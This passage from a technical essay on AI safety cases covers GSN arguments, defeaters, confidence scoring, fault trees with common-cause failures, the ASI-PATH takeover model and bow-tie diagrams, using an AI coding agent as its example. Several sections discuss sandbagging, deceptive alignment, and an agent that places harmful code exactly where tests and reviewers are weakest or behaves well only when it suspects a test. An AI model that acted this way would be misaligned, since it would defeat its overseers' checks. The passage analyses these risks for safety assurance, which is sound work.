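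The arrows from G2 to Sn1 and Sn2 also look like two separate supports, although the reviewer sees the test results before making a decision. GSN has no symbol for one item of evidence depending on another. SCSC's advice on reviewing does include a check for this, with the example of two forms of evidence based on the same flawed model of the system, but a reader who knows only the symbols would not know to make it.

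A strategy that argues over each listed hazard leaves out any hazard missing from the list. If nobody at the company has considered a change that slowly corrupts the backups, the diagram has no goal about backups and no visible gap in the evidence, so it looks complete. A1 shows that the list could be incomplete, but its wording would be the same whether the company had spent an hour or a year on the list. An author could replace A1 with a goal about the list's completeness and support it with a record of how the company searched for hazards and who checked the search. Reviewers could then criticise the search, although no search can prove that nothing is missing.

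Sandbagging is harder to detect from the drawing. A low score in Sn4 might mean that the agent cannot hide harmful code, or that it can but deliberately did badly on the test. Sn4 would look the same in both cases. The score supports G4 only if the agent was trying, and the drawing doesn't show that condition unless the author added it as a goal or an assumption.

### The cyber inability template

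Goemans and colleagues did add it. Their November 2024 template sets out an inability argument about cyberattacks, an argument that a model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Google DeepMind's case about scheming and the earlier sketch by Buhl and colleagues are inability arguments too. The sketch relies on a list of capability "red lines" and evidence that the model crosses none of them, but Buhl and colleagues did not claim that an argument of this form would be sound.

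The template includes a claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. An argument node splits this into one claim about conventional attacks and another about novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a person without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure with the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer tests for this indirectly with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. If the model scores below a threshold that represents the apprentice's level, the developer concludes that the model cannot raise the non-expert to that level.

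This conclusion assumes that the exercises adequately represent real attacks and that the threshold adequately represents a real apprentice's skill. Goemans and colleagues propose to support both assumptions with experiments and expert estimates, and they also list reasons to doubt them. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose exercises that the model does badly on.

The conclusion also requires that the test drew out the model's full ability. The template splits this into one claim that the evaluators tried hard enough and another that the model was not sandbagging. The main evidence against sandbagging comes from fine-tuning, which here means further training on examples of successful solutions. The reasoning is that a model could not keep its ability hidden through such training unless its capabilities had jumped suddenly, which a developer might notice by tracking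 successive models. Goemans and colleagues also note that this evidence could fail if the examples suit the model badly or the training does not carry over to new problems. They thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but by 2026 Anthropic was giving one form of sandbagging its own sub-claim.

The template relies throughout on side-claims that the developer has overlooked nothing. Goemans and colleagues support some of these with expert advice and leave others as assumptions, including the claim that poor effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a test to understate a model's ability. They describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. One side-claim, that conventional and novel attacks together make up all attacks, is true by definition, because "novel" covers whatever is not conventional. Every attack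 nobody has imagined therefore falls into the novel branch, where the developer has no list of risk models to test.

### Evidence without an argument

The claim in the novel branch is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Three items of evidence sit directly beneath it: the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and can take the system offline quickly. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects the evidence to the claim.

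GSN allows an arrow from a goal straight to a solution, but Goemans and colleagues require authors to refine a claim until it is specific enough for evidence to support it, and the claim here is one of the broadest in the template. The missing argument would have to be roughly that the developer will notice any new kind of attack and withdraw the system before serious harm occurs, so the remaining risk is acceptable. That argument supports a weaker claim than "no risk", and it depends on the developer acting in time. Goemans and colleagues also note that harm could occur faster than monitoring can catch it, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the template included the argument, each of these doubts would count against a particular step.

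Feakins and colleagues' larger complaint is that AI safety cases cover too little of a system's life. AI researchers justify safety cases partly by their use in other industries, but that history is relevant only if AI safety cases adopt those industries' methods. In established practice, a safety case follows a system from the start of development until its retirement. Engineers make an aircraft safe to fly by reducing its hazards at every stage, and trials such as simulated bird strikes are one step among many. AI safety cases, they argue, mostly defend the release of a finished model because tests found nothing dangerous. The inability template fits this description, since its evidence about conventional attacks comes almost entirely from tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some AI researchers discuss earlier stages, though only briefly. Their complaint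 would be stronger with better evidence that safety cases covering a system's whole life prevent accidents.

Their alternative is a GSN case study whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. A strategy divides this goal by two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while hiding different aims. The other is a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each event has goals for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with solutions beneath them.

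They illustrate the underlying risk analysis with the weapons hazard. The model learns dangerous knowledge from its training data, which is too vast for developers to filter completely. Training on human feedback reduces but does not eliminate the risk that the model will pass this knowledge on. Deliberative alignment also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Whoever is responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept what remains, including side effects such as the model flattering users more because of the human feedback. Unlike the inability template, this kind of argument gives a reviewer a record of what the developer did about the hazard before testing.

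The case study's hazard list is still incomplete. Feakins and colleagues describe their two events as two of many, so controlling both would not establish a top goal about catastrophic impact in general. Their solutions also come from published AI safety research rather than the records of one developer's system. That is reasonable for an illustration, but it leaves open whether a real developer could fill in every stage convincingly.

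### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

One way to repair a GSN argument is to include the objections in the diagram. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types, all of which could apply to the argument about the coding agent. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. If an agent-written change has already broken payments for some customers, that rebuts G2. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a test server that was running an old copy of the code. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim might not follow even from accurate evidence. Sandbagging, for example, undercuts the step from Sn4 to G4.

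Version 3 of the GSN standard introduced symbols for such objections. A dashed arrow with an open head runs from the challenge, which is itself a goal or a solution, to its target. A cross over an element or an arrow marks it as defeated. An author can also challenge a challenge and, if the reply succeeds, restore the original element. According to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), the working group added these symbols with Charles Haddon-Cave's criticisms of bias in safety cases in mind. Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

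SCSC warns that authors often challenge valid evidence when they should challenge the inference from it. If the coding agent was sandbagging, the report in Sn4 is still an accurate record of a low score. A cross over Sn4 would suggest a mistake in the testing, and the company might run the same test again. The cross belongs on the arrow from G4 to Sn4, where it means that a low score is not enough to support G4.

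The symbols also don't determine how defeating one goal affects the goals above it. If a challenge defeats G5, someone still has to decide whether G1 is defeated too. SCSC leaves this to expert judgement, and in one of its examples a goal loses one of its three supporting goals but remains valid with weaker support. This is hard to reconcile with the strict meaning of the solid arrow. If the author needed all three goals for a sufficient argument, the remaining two might not be enough, and the diagram doesn't show how much support was lost.

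Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby tried to make the method more demanding in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want each step to be deductive where possible, so that the sub-claims guarantee the claim above them. They also want authors to search systematically for defeaters and record how they handled each one. An argument meets their standard, which they call indefeasibility, if no credible new information would overturn its conclusion.

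A step can be made deductive by stating the assumption it relies on. "The tests passed, so the change will not break payments" becomes deductive with the added premise that the tests catch every fault that could break payments. This doesn't make the company any surer that the software is safe, but a reviewer can now challenge the premise, which was previously implicit in the arrow. In a related method, eliminative argumentation, authors raise doubts about each part of an argument and try to remove them one at a time. They can stop questioning a step when it is true by definition, as Goemans and colleagues do with their division of attacks into conventional and novel.

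Both methods depend on how well people search for defeaters. A diagram without defeaters might describe a strong argument or one that nobody has examined. Authors could also fill a diagram with weak objections and answer them all, making the argument look severely tested. To counter this, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend bringing in challengers from outside the developer who are explicitly tasked with finding flaws. They suggest then prioritising defeaters by how much each could reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it threatens the logic of the argument, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve.

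A checklist could make the search for defeaters depend less on individual imagination. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) offers one based on published safety cases, but leaves testing it with users to future work. It covers software-controlled physical systems, so an AI developer would probably need to add other defeaters, such as a system that fails a test on purpose.

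### Separate arguments about confidence

Another fix is to keep the main argument short and put the reasons for trusting it in a second argument. In version 3 of GSN, a small solid square on an arrow shows that the step has a separate confidence argument. Authors can also put the square on an element that refers to a document, such as a solution, when the doubt is about the document itself.

SCSC illustrates this with an imaginary insulin pump. The main argument refers to the pump's design documents, and the two squares on this reference mark different doubts: whether the documents are trustworthy, since the word processor might have introduced errors, and whether they are the right documents for a pump that a patient may have altered. For each doubt, the confidence argument covers whether there is any evidence of the problem and how much the problem, if real, would weaken the rest of the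 case. Word processor errors matter little because testing the finished pump should reveal a design error from any source.

For the coding agent, the most useful place for a square is the arrow from G4 to Sn4. In the attached argument, the company would explain why the low score reflects the agent's full ability, perhaps with fine-tuning results of the kind that Goemans and colleagues describe. It would also have to consider what else would catch hidden harmful code if the score were misleading. In this example nothing else would, since G4 is there because the reviewer might miss such code. The company should therefore worry much more about this doubt than the pump's makers do about their word processor.

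Separating the arguments keeps the main diagram readable, but a hurried reader may never open the second diagram. The arrows in the confidence argument also represent claims that the support is sufficient, and readers can doubt those claims too. At some point an author has to stop adding arguments and rely on judgement.

### Confidence as a number

Numbers seem to solve this problem because they can show degrees of support, which an arrow cannot. Goemans and colleagues point out that their claims are binary, so a claim with enough support counts as true. They suggest giving each claim a probability and carrying the probabilities up to the top claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried this on a fragment of the template with seven components, all of which the top claim required.

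Barrett, Fox and colleagues used two methods to calculate confidence in the top claim. The product method multiplies the confidence levels of the components. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt in each component, which is 100% minus its confidence, and subtracts the total from 100%. If each of the seven components has a confidence of 95%, the product method gives about 70% for the top claim and the sum of doubts gives 65%. To reach 95% at the top by either method, each component needs about 99.3%, since 0.993 to the seventh power is 0.952 and seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues think that such high confidence would be very hard to justify, especially for judgements about future events, and that a complete safety case would be harder still. With 70 components, each would need about 99.93% for the top claim to reach 95%.

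The product method assumes that the components are independent, while the sum of doubts gives a safe minimum even if they are not. Barrett, Fox and colleagues note that confidence might improve if several different arguments supported the same claim. Independence matters even more here. If two arguments each have a one in ten chance of being wrong, and they fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is one in a hundred. But if automated tests and a human reviewer both rely on the same misreading of a task, the chance could stay close to one in ten. The GSN diagram would look the same in both cases, so whoever does the calculation has to find out about the shared misreading from another source.

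Confidence in an argument is also different from the risk it describes. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster, who predicts sun and separately has a record of being right 19 times in 20. The difference matters greatly for very small risks. Buhl and colleagues' sketch has a target of less than one in ten million per year. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in its argument for meeting that target, and the true chance is one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. The overall chance is then about 5% of one in a thousand, or one in 20,000, which is 500 times the target. The one in a thousand is invented, but with any similar figure the result depends almost entirely on the 5% doubt rather than the number in the claim.

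To get the numbers for individual components, Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method in which language models play a panel of experts who give estimates and revise them in rounds. Others can repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning. But an estimate that comes out the same every time can still be wrong, and panellists built from similar models may overlook the same things. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but reported that the attempt was still useful because estimating can improve the safety case.

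Even with good inputs, the formulas may be wrong. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway tested proposals of this kind in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). Proponents had usually demonstrated their technique on an example where it gave a plausible answer, so Graydon and Holloway looked for cases where it gave an implausible one, and found some. They concluded that the techniques need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

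Supporters of structured arguments have also been cautious about numbers. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a "calculus of confidence" was still a research topic, and in many situations engineers would deal with the defeaters and then judge the remaining confidence "adequate". Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can capture confidence, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) adopts this position for computer checking of Assurance 2.0 arguments. Goemans and colleagues chose a verbal threshold for overall risk because they thought a numerical one would imply more rigour than anyone could yet achieve. On this evidence, confidence scores can help a developer find the weakest part of its argument, but a board should not treat the score for the top-level claim as the probability that the system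 is safe.

### How much structure is ideal

Each of these repairs adds elements to the diagram. Adding intermediate goals, defeaters, replies and confidence arguments to the coding agent's argument could easily give it several times as many elements as the original 13, and readers would have more to get through before reaching the evidence. AISI considers it an open question how much structure is ideal, and notes that GSN and CAE can also handle arguments that combine a structured upper part with unstructured portions.

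That mixture would suit the coding agent. The split into hazards is easy to draw, and a reviewer can quickly see that G5 has no support. But to judge whether fine-tuning would reveal a hidden ability, a reviewer needs to know which examples the evaluators used, how long they trained the agent and how its scores changed. These details don't fit in a circle, and SCSC counts the "essay in the box" among the common errors in GSN. The company could divide the experiment into a dozen more goals, but a reviewer who doubted the result would still have to read the experimental report.

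## Fault trees and combinations of failures

The coding agent's reviewer sees the test results before deciding, and GSN has no symbol for this dependence. A fault tree can represent it and show how much it matters. To draw one, an analyst starts with one unwanted event, called the top event, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Andrews and Tolo, in *Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory (D2T2)*, trace the method to an early 1960s Bell Telephone Laboratories study of how a Minuteman nuclear missile might launch by accident.

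The nuclear power industry took up fault trees next. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. The standard reference is the *Fault Tree Handbook*, which Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NASA was slower to adopt such methods. Its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. The result discouraged the agency from further quantitative risk analysis until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

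### Gates and minimal cut sets

The failures at the bottom of a fault tree are basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. Logic gates connect them to the events above. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, while the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does.

The arithmetic is simple if the inputs are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. For an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the inputs. For an OR gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each input does not occur and subtracts the result from 1. In an example from *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026), a drone crashes into a person if any of three failures occurs: a damaged rotor (probability 0.7), a miscalculation (0.2) or lost messages (0.5). The chance of avoiding all three is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5,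 or 0.12, so the probability of a crash is 0.88. Adding the three probabilities would give 1.4, which is impossible. Addition is a good approximation only when the probabilities are small.

A cut set is a list of failures that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one of them would prevent the top event. Andrews and Tolo, in *Next Generation Fault Tree Analysis Methods*, give an example in which the top event requires (A or C) and (B or C). The combinations AB, AC and C all cause it, but AC is not minimal because C is enough without A. The minimal cut sets are therefore {A, B} and {C}. This list is useful even without probabilities, because a set with only one member is a single failure that can cause the top event on its own.

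The top event occurs if at least one minimal cut set occurs. To calculate its probability exactly, the analyst adds the probabilities of the cut sets, subtracts the overlap between each pair, adds back the overlap among each group of three, and so on. A large tree can have far too many cut sets for this, so commercial software usually relies on approximations and may drop the least likely sets. Andrews and Tolo warn that dropping them can cause significant errors.

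### A harmful change that reaches customers

In the coding agent example, the top event is that a harmful change reaches customers. The simplest tree has one AND gate with three basic events below it: the agent submits a harmful change, the tests miss it, and the reviewer misses it. Suppose that one change in a hundred is harmful and that the tests and the reviewer each miss one harmful change in ten. If the failures are independent, the probability for each change is

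0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

A company whose agent submits 10,000 changes a year would expect 100 of them to be harmful and one of those to reach customers. The tree has a single minimal cut set, which contains all three events, so preventing any one of them would prevent the accident.

Independence here means that the reviewer is as likely to catch a harmful change that passed the tests as one that failed them. This is unlikely, because a failed test shows the reviewer where to look, while a row of passes may lead them to only skim the change.

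### When the tests and the reviewer fail together

In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen explain that common-cause failure can undo the benefit of redundancy. They date the nuclear industry's first guidance on modelling it to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study.

Some shared causes are easy to draw. Andrews and Tolo analyse a pressure vessel with a main cooling system and two auxiliary systems that start if the main one fails. All three take power from the same supply, so the analyst places the failure of that supply under both the main and the auxiliary branches. This failure forms a minimal cut set on its own because it disables all three systems.

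When analysts cannot spell out every shared cause like this, they often use the beta-factor model, which dates from the 1970s. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause and disable all the redundant components at once. If each of two safeguards fails with probability q, the shared part is βq and the independent part is (1 − β)q. The probability that both fail is approximately

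((1 − β)q)² + βq

Suppose a fifth of each safeguard's failures are shared because the reviewer trusts the test results. With q = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the independent part is 0.08 and the shared part is 0.02. Both safeguards then miss a harmful change with probability 0.08² + 0.02, or 0.0264, instead of 0.01. The probability of the top event rises from 0.0001 to 0.000264, and the company should expect between two and three harmful releases a year instead of one.

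The revised tree has four basic events:

| Label | Basic event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| H | The agent submits a harmful change | 0.01 |
| X | The tests miss it for an unshared reason | 0.08 |
| Y | The reviewer misses it for an unshared reason | 0.08 |
| Z | Both miss it because the reviewer trusts the tests | 0.02 |

One OR gate joins X and Z under "the tests miss it", and another joins Y and Z under "the reviewer misses it". An AND gate joins these two events with H. Apart from H, the tree has the same structure as Andrews and Tolo's example with A, B and C. The minimal cut sets are {H, X, Y} and {H, Z}.

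The set {H, Z} is new, and it shows that a single failure can now defeat both safeguards. Its probability is 0.0002, compared with 0.000064 for {H, X, Y}, so it accounts for about three quarters of the total. (Adding the two counts their overlap twice. The exact total is 0.00026272, a difference too small to matter here.)

The result is sensitive to β:

| Shared fraction of failures (β) | Probability that both safeguards miss | Probability of the top event |
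|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.000100 |
| 0.05 | 0.0140 | 0.000140 |
| 0.2 | 0.0264 | 0.000264 |
| 0.5 | 0.0525 | 0.000525 |
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.001000 |

Once β exceeds about 8%, the shared cause contributes more than all the independent failures combined. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which is about the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, also makes the general point that when safeguards are individually reliable, even a small common cause can account for most of the chance that they all fail.

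This affects what the company should fix. With β at 0.2, halving the tests' independent failures reduces the top event's probability by 12%, while halving the shared failures reduces it by 38%. One way to reduce shared failures is to have reviewers record a first judgement before they see the test results. The company could also measure the dependence by planting 1,000 harmful changes. The tests should miss about 100 of them. The reviewer will miss about 10 of those 100 if the failures are independent, or about 26 if β is 0.2.

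The beta-factor model fits this case imperfectly. The NRC describes a common-cause group as a set of components that are usually similar, for instance in manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A test suite and a human reviewer are not similar. The tests can also mislead the reviewer but not the reverse, and a single β does not show that direction. It still gives a useful estimate of the damage, which is better than assuming none. In the NRC's experience with nuclear plants, increased potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the risk from a deficiency.

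### Shared failures among AI systems

The fit is much better when AI models do both jobs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers AI models that write software, defend it, and attack it to find weaknesses. If the models are alike, they may all overlook the same defect. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself.

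In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) measured shared failures by repeating a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program and often failed on the same inputs. The new experiment replaced the programmers with five coding agent systems, which ran 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed an initial screen of 200 test cases, and the researchers ran those 48 on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

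The redundancy still helped. Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures by about two thirds, from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. But if three programs each failed 387 times per million inputs independently, a majority would fail less than once per million. The experiment compared whole programs rather than code with tests or reviews, so it doesn't provide a β for the coding agent example. It does show that using different models, or even different companies' agents, is not enough to justify setting β to zero.

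*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to methods for making AI systems safe. If ten methods each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is 0.0000000001 if the failures are independent and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven possible causes of failure and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these causes. They argue that researchers should often prefer a method that fails under different conditions from the others to a more reliable one that fails whenever the others do. Their analysis is theoretical, so it identifies possible common causes but does not measure them.

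### ASI-PATH

Fault trees can also describe accidents that have never happened. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) presents a fault tree model, ASI-PATH, in which an AI improves itself repeatedly, becomes much more intelligent than humans, gains the power to dominate the world and causes a global catastrophe.

The fault tree's top event, a catastrophe caused by an AI, requires six conditions. Three of them let the AI gain control: superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, people build a "seed" AI capable of it, and containment fails. The other three lead the AI to use that control to cause a catastrophe: human attempts to give it safe goals fail, it does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it. Because AND gates join the six conditions, preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe.

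Lower down, OR gates represent alternative routes. The seed AI could have a new design or be an emulation of a whole human brain. The emulation branch has an AND gate because it requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation. Several branches include an "other" box for routes that Barrett and Baum had not identified. These boxes at least show that the list is incomplete, although people tend to give too little weight to causes that a tree does not name.

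Barrett and Baum also had to draw a tree without knowing how its failures combine. They list four safety measures that developers could build into the seed AI, including safe goals and goals that remain stable as it improves. An AND gate is correct if any one measure is enough to keep the AI safe, since all four must then fail, but an OR gate is correct if every measure is necessary. They marked the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested that a later analyst could assign a probability to each version. If each measure independently had a 50% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure would be about 6% with an AND gate and 94% with an OR gate.

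The containment branch has a similar problem, which they did not point out. They write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail or if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. They then restate this as the AI taking off and not being contained, which requires both. Readers can miss a switch between "or" and "and" in prose, but a fault tree needs one gate or the other, so anyone calculating from ASI-PATH would have to choose one.

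Barrett and Baum did not make this calculation. They left the probabilities to future research because many were highly uncertain. Multiplying six estimates would also be risky, since the conditions may not be independent. For example, Barrett and Baum cite Nick Bostrom's argument that nobody could deter an AI powerful enough to take over. If Bostrom is right, the sixth condition is almost certain once the first three hold, and estimating it separately would make the catastrophe seem less likely than it is. The model also leaves out catastrophes that do not involve self-improvement, and the part about safe goals assumes that humans can do nothing useful after takeoff.

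### Pathway models from 2025 and 2026

Barrett and Baum argued that analysing the pathways to an AI catastrophe was not fundamentally different from analysing other technological disasters. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a 2026 workshop of 22 experts, are more doubtful. They consider classical risk assessment a poor fit for language models because it relies on known failure modes, while language models have opaque decision logic and can fail in ways that hide the error.

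Researchers have therefore recently tended to use fault trees alongside other tools. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, name them as a typical way to work out the sequence of events between a hazard and its harm. Their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks combine four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability that each step of the attack succeeds, and the damage. Experts estimate each quantity as a range, first without AI and then with it, and a computer draws repeatedly from those ranges to produce a distribution of possible losses. A standard fault tree could give the probability or frequency of a successful attack, but not the damage it would do.

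Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control over AI as well. Carlucci and colleagues object that the numbers needed for that risk do not exist. There is no established way to break loss of control into measurable steps, there has been no catastrophic case from which to estimate a rate, and tests of what models are inclined to do are still immature.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids this difficulty by drawing flowcharts without probabilities for six kinds of catastrophe. He also distinguishes linear pathways, such as a person using a model to make a weapon, from non-linear ones that involve feedback or cascading effects, and recommends traditional risk methods only for the linear pathways. Fault trees also appear inside other diagrams, including a bow-tie published in 2026.

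### Feedback, order and partial failure

Chin's distinction reflects a limit in the definition of a fault tree. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) defines a fault tree as a directed graph without loops, in which each basic event has the value 0 (working) or 1 (failed). Three things that matter for the coding agent do not fit this definition.

Fault trees do not show feedback. Suppose a reviewer's approvals are used to train the agent that submits the changes. The retrained agent submits different changes, and a run of good ones may make the reviewer less careful. An analyst could draw a separate tree for each month with updated probabilities, but the trees would not show why the probabilities had changed.

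An AND gate also omits the order of events. Suppose that the agent edits its code and the tests run. The tests check the code that customers will receive only if they run after the edit; otherwise, the company may release code that nobody has tested. The gate gives the same output in either case because it depends only on whether both events occurred. The analyst can work around this by writing "the agent edits the code after the tests run" as a basic event, but must then estimate its probability outside the tree.

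Partial failure is also hard to represent. A reviewer might read half of a change carefully and skim the rest, but an event in the tree either happens or doesn't. Andrews and Tolo describe the same difficulty with train derailments, which depend on combinations of speed and track condition. Both vary continuously, so the analyst has to choose cut-off points and make them pessimistic. If the reviewer slowly becomes less attentive, the analyst can raise the probability of a miss from 0.1 to 0.3, which triples the top event's probability in the original tree. But the diagram doesn't show the decline, so someone has to notice it first.

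### An agent that chooses its moment

The worst problem with applying fault trees to AI is that the failure probabilities may depend on the agent's choices. A worn pump is not more likely to fail because the backup pump is under repair. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes an AI system that has different goals from those its designers intended and obeys commands only when they do not interfere with its goals. No fixed failure rate describes such a system, because it could obey in every trial and disobey when it has something to gain.

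The coding agent example shows how misleading the arithmetic can become. Suppose the tests would miss a fault in one change out of ten, and the reviewer would independently miss one in ten. Both would then miss a fault in one change out of a hundred. If the agent can recognise those changes, and puts harmful code in all of them and nowhere else, it still submits harmful changes at a rate of 0.01. The three basic events have the same probabilities as before, but every harmful change gets through, so the top event's probability is 0.01, 100 times the original answer.

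The beta factor does not correct this error, because it accounts for dependence between the two safeguards but not for a harmful change that depends on their weaknesses. Planting faults at random would not reveal the problem either, because that measures how often the safeguards miss an average fault, and this agent's faults are not average. The original tree may still be adequate for honest mistakes. A developer that cannot rule out sabotage should calculate a separate result that assumes the agent will find at least some of the gaps.

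### Extensions and their costs

Dynamic fault trees add gates for timing and order. A priority-AND gate, for example, requires its inputs to fail in a particular sequence, so the analyst can use it to show that the agent edited the code after the tests ran. Other gates represent spare parts that start working only when the main part fails.

These additions make the calculation harder. Analysts often use a Markov model, which lists every possible state of the system and the rate at which it moves from one state to another. A system of 20 components that each either work or fail has more than a million states. To keep the model small, analysts solve the affected part of the tree separately and put the result back. Andrews and Tolo point out that this does not work well when the dependent events are far apart in the tree, because the affected part may then be the whole tree. *Safety Analysis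 for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) describes several variants, including a restricted type that is efficient to analyse but cannot express ordered failures, and a more expressive type that lacks efficient methods of analysis.

Andrews and Tolo developed D2T2 to handle dependent events wherever they occur. They keep the ordinary fault tree as the diagram, partly because engineers and regulators already know how to review it, and put the dependent events into small separate models. In the cooling system, for example, two pumps share the load. If one fails, the other has to carry all of it, and its failure rate rises 250-fold, from 2 per 100,000 hours to 5 per 1,000 hours. A Markov model of just these two pumps captures the effect.

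The method then combines the results using a binary decision diagram, which branches on whether each event occurred, one event at a time, so that no combination is counted twice. For the coding agent, the diagram would branch on H first, then on Z, and on X and Y only if Z had not occurred. This gives the exact figure of 0.00026272. The method takes more computation, and for some large trees the full diagram can't be built, so the analyst still has to drop some cut sets. D2T2 also needs data about the dependencies, which Andrews and Tolo say are even scarcer than data about individual failures. For the coding agent, someone would still have to measure how much the test results influence the reviewer.

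Analysts can instead convert the tree to a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. The reviewer's single miss rate of 0.1 would become two rates. If β is 0.2, the reviewer misses about 26% of the harmful changes that the tests missed and about 8% of those that the tests caught. Unlike β, these rates show which safeguard influences the other. Jackson and colleagues add that analysts can update a Bayesian network with new test results or incidents. A dynamic version repeats the variables at each time step, so that this month's approvals can influence next month's agent. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis* (2015) cites software that converts dynamic fault trees to this form.

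But the tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues report that well-calibrated estimates are difficult to get from experts. The network also lacks the fault tree's simple layout, which lets a reader follow the gates down from the accident to its causes.

A Bayesian network can include the agent that chooses when to act, with arrows from the gaps in the tests and the review to the harmful change. But the company then has to estimate how often the agent would exploit a gap it noticed. An agent with a reason to hide this could behave well whenever it suspected a test, which would make the estimate too low.

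## Bow-tie diagrams and the barriers around one event

A fault tree stops at its top event, so it leaves out whatever limits the damage afterwards. If a harmful change reaches customers, the company can still withdraw it, and a fast response may confine the harm to a few of them. A bow-tie diagram puts threats and preventive barriers to the left of the event, and consequences and mitigating barriers to the right.

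*Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) traces bow-ties to the 1980s, when they appeared in material from the chemical company ICI and in some Australian courses. The inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion on a North Sea oil platform criticised how poorly the industry understood its hazards, and bow-ties became popular afterwards. Shell then developed the method further and built it into its safety management. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram*, the oil and gas industry first used the technique to develop safety cases.

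### Parts and rules

For years, companies drew bow-ties by their own rules. In 2018, the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute published a common set of rules. The table defines the main terms from those rules in plain words, with an example of each from the coding agent.

| Part | Meaning | Coding agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An activity or material that could do harm | Releasing agent-written changes to live payment software |
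| Threat | Something that could cause the top event by itself if there were no barriers | The agent misunderstands its task |
| Preventive barrier | A safeguard that can stop a threat before the top event | Automated tests, with a rule that blocks any change that fails |
| Top event | The moment when control over the hazard is lost | A harmful change reaches customers |
| Mitigating barrier | A safeguard that prevents or reduces a consequence after the top event | An alarm on failed payments that restores the previous version |
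| Consequence | The resulting harm | Customers cannot pay |
| Degradation factor | Something that weakens a barrier | The reviewer trusts passing tests too much |
| Degradation control | A measure against a degradation factor | The reviewer records a first judgement before seeing the test results |

Every barrier must be effective, independent and auditable. A preventive barrier is effective if it can stop the threat completely, even if it sometimes fails. A barrier that responds to a problem also needs three working elements, which detect the problem, decide what to do and act. The table pairs the tests with a blocking rule because tests alone only detect a fault. If a company releases changes that fail the tests, it does not have a barrier.

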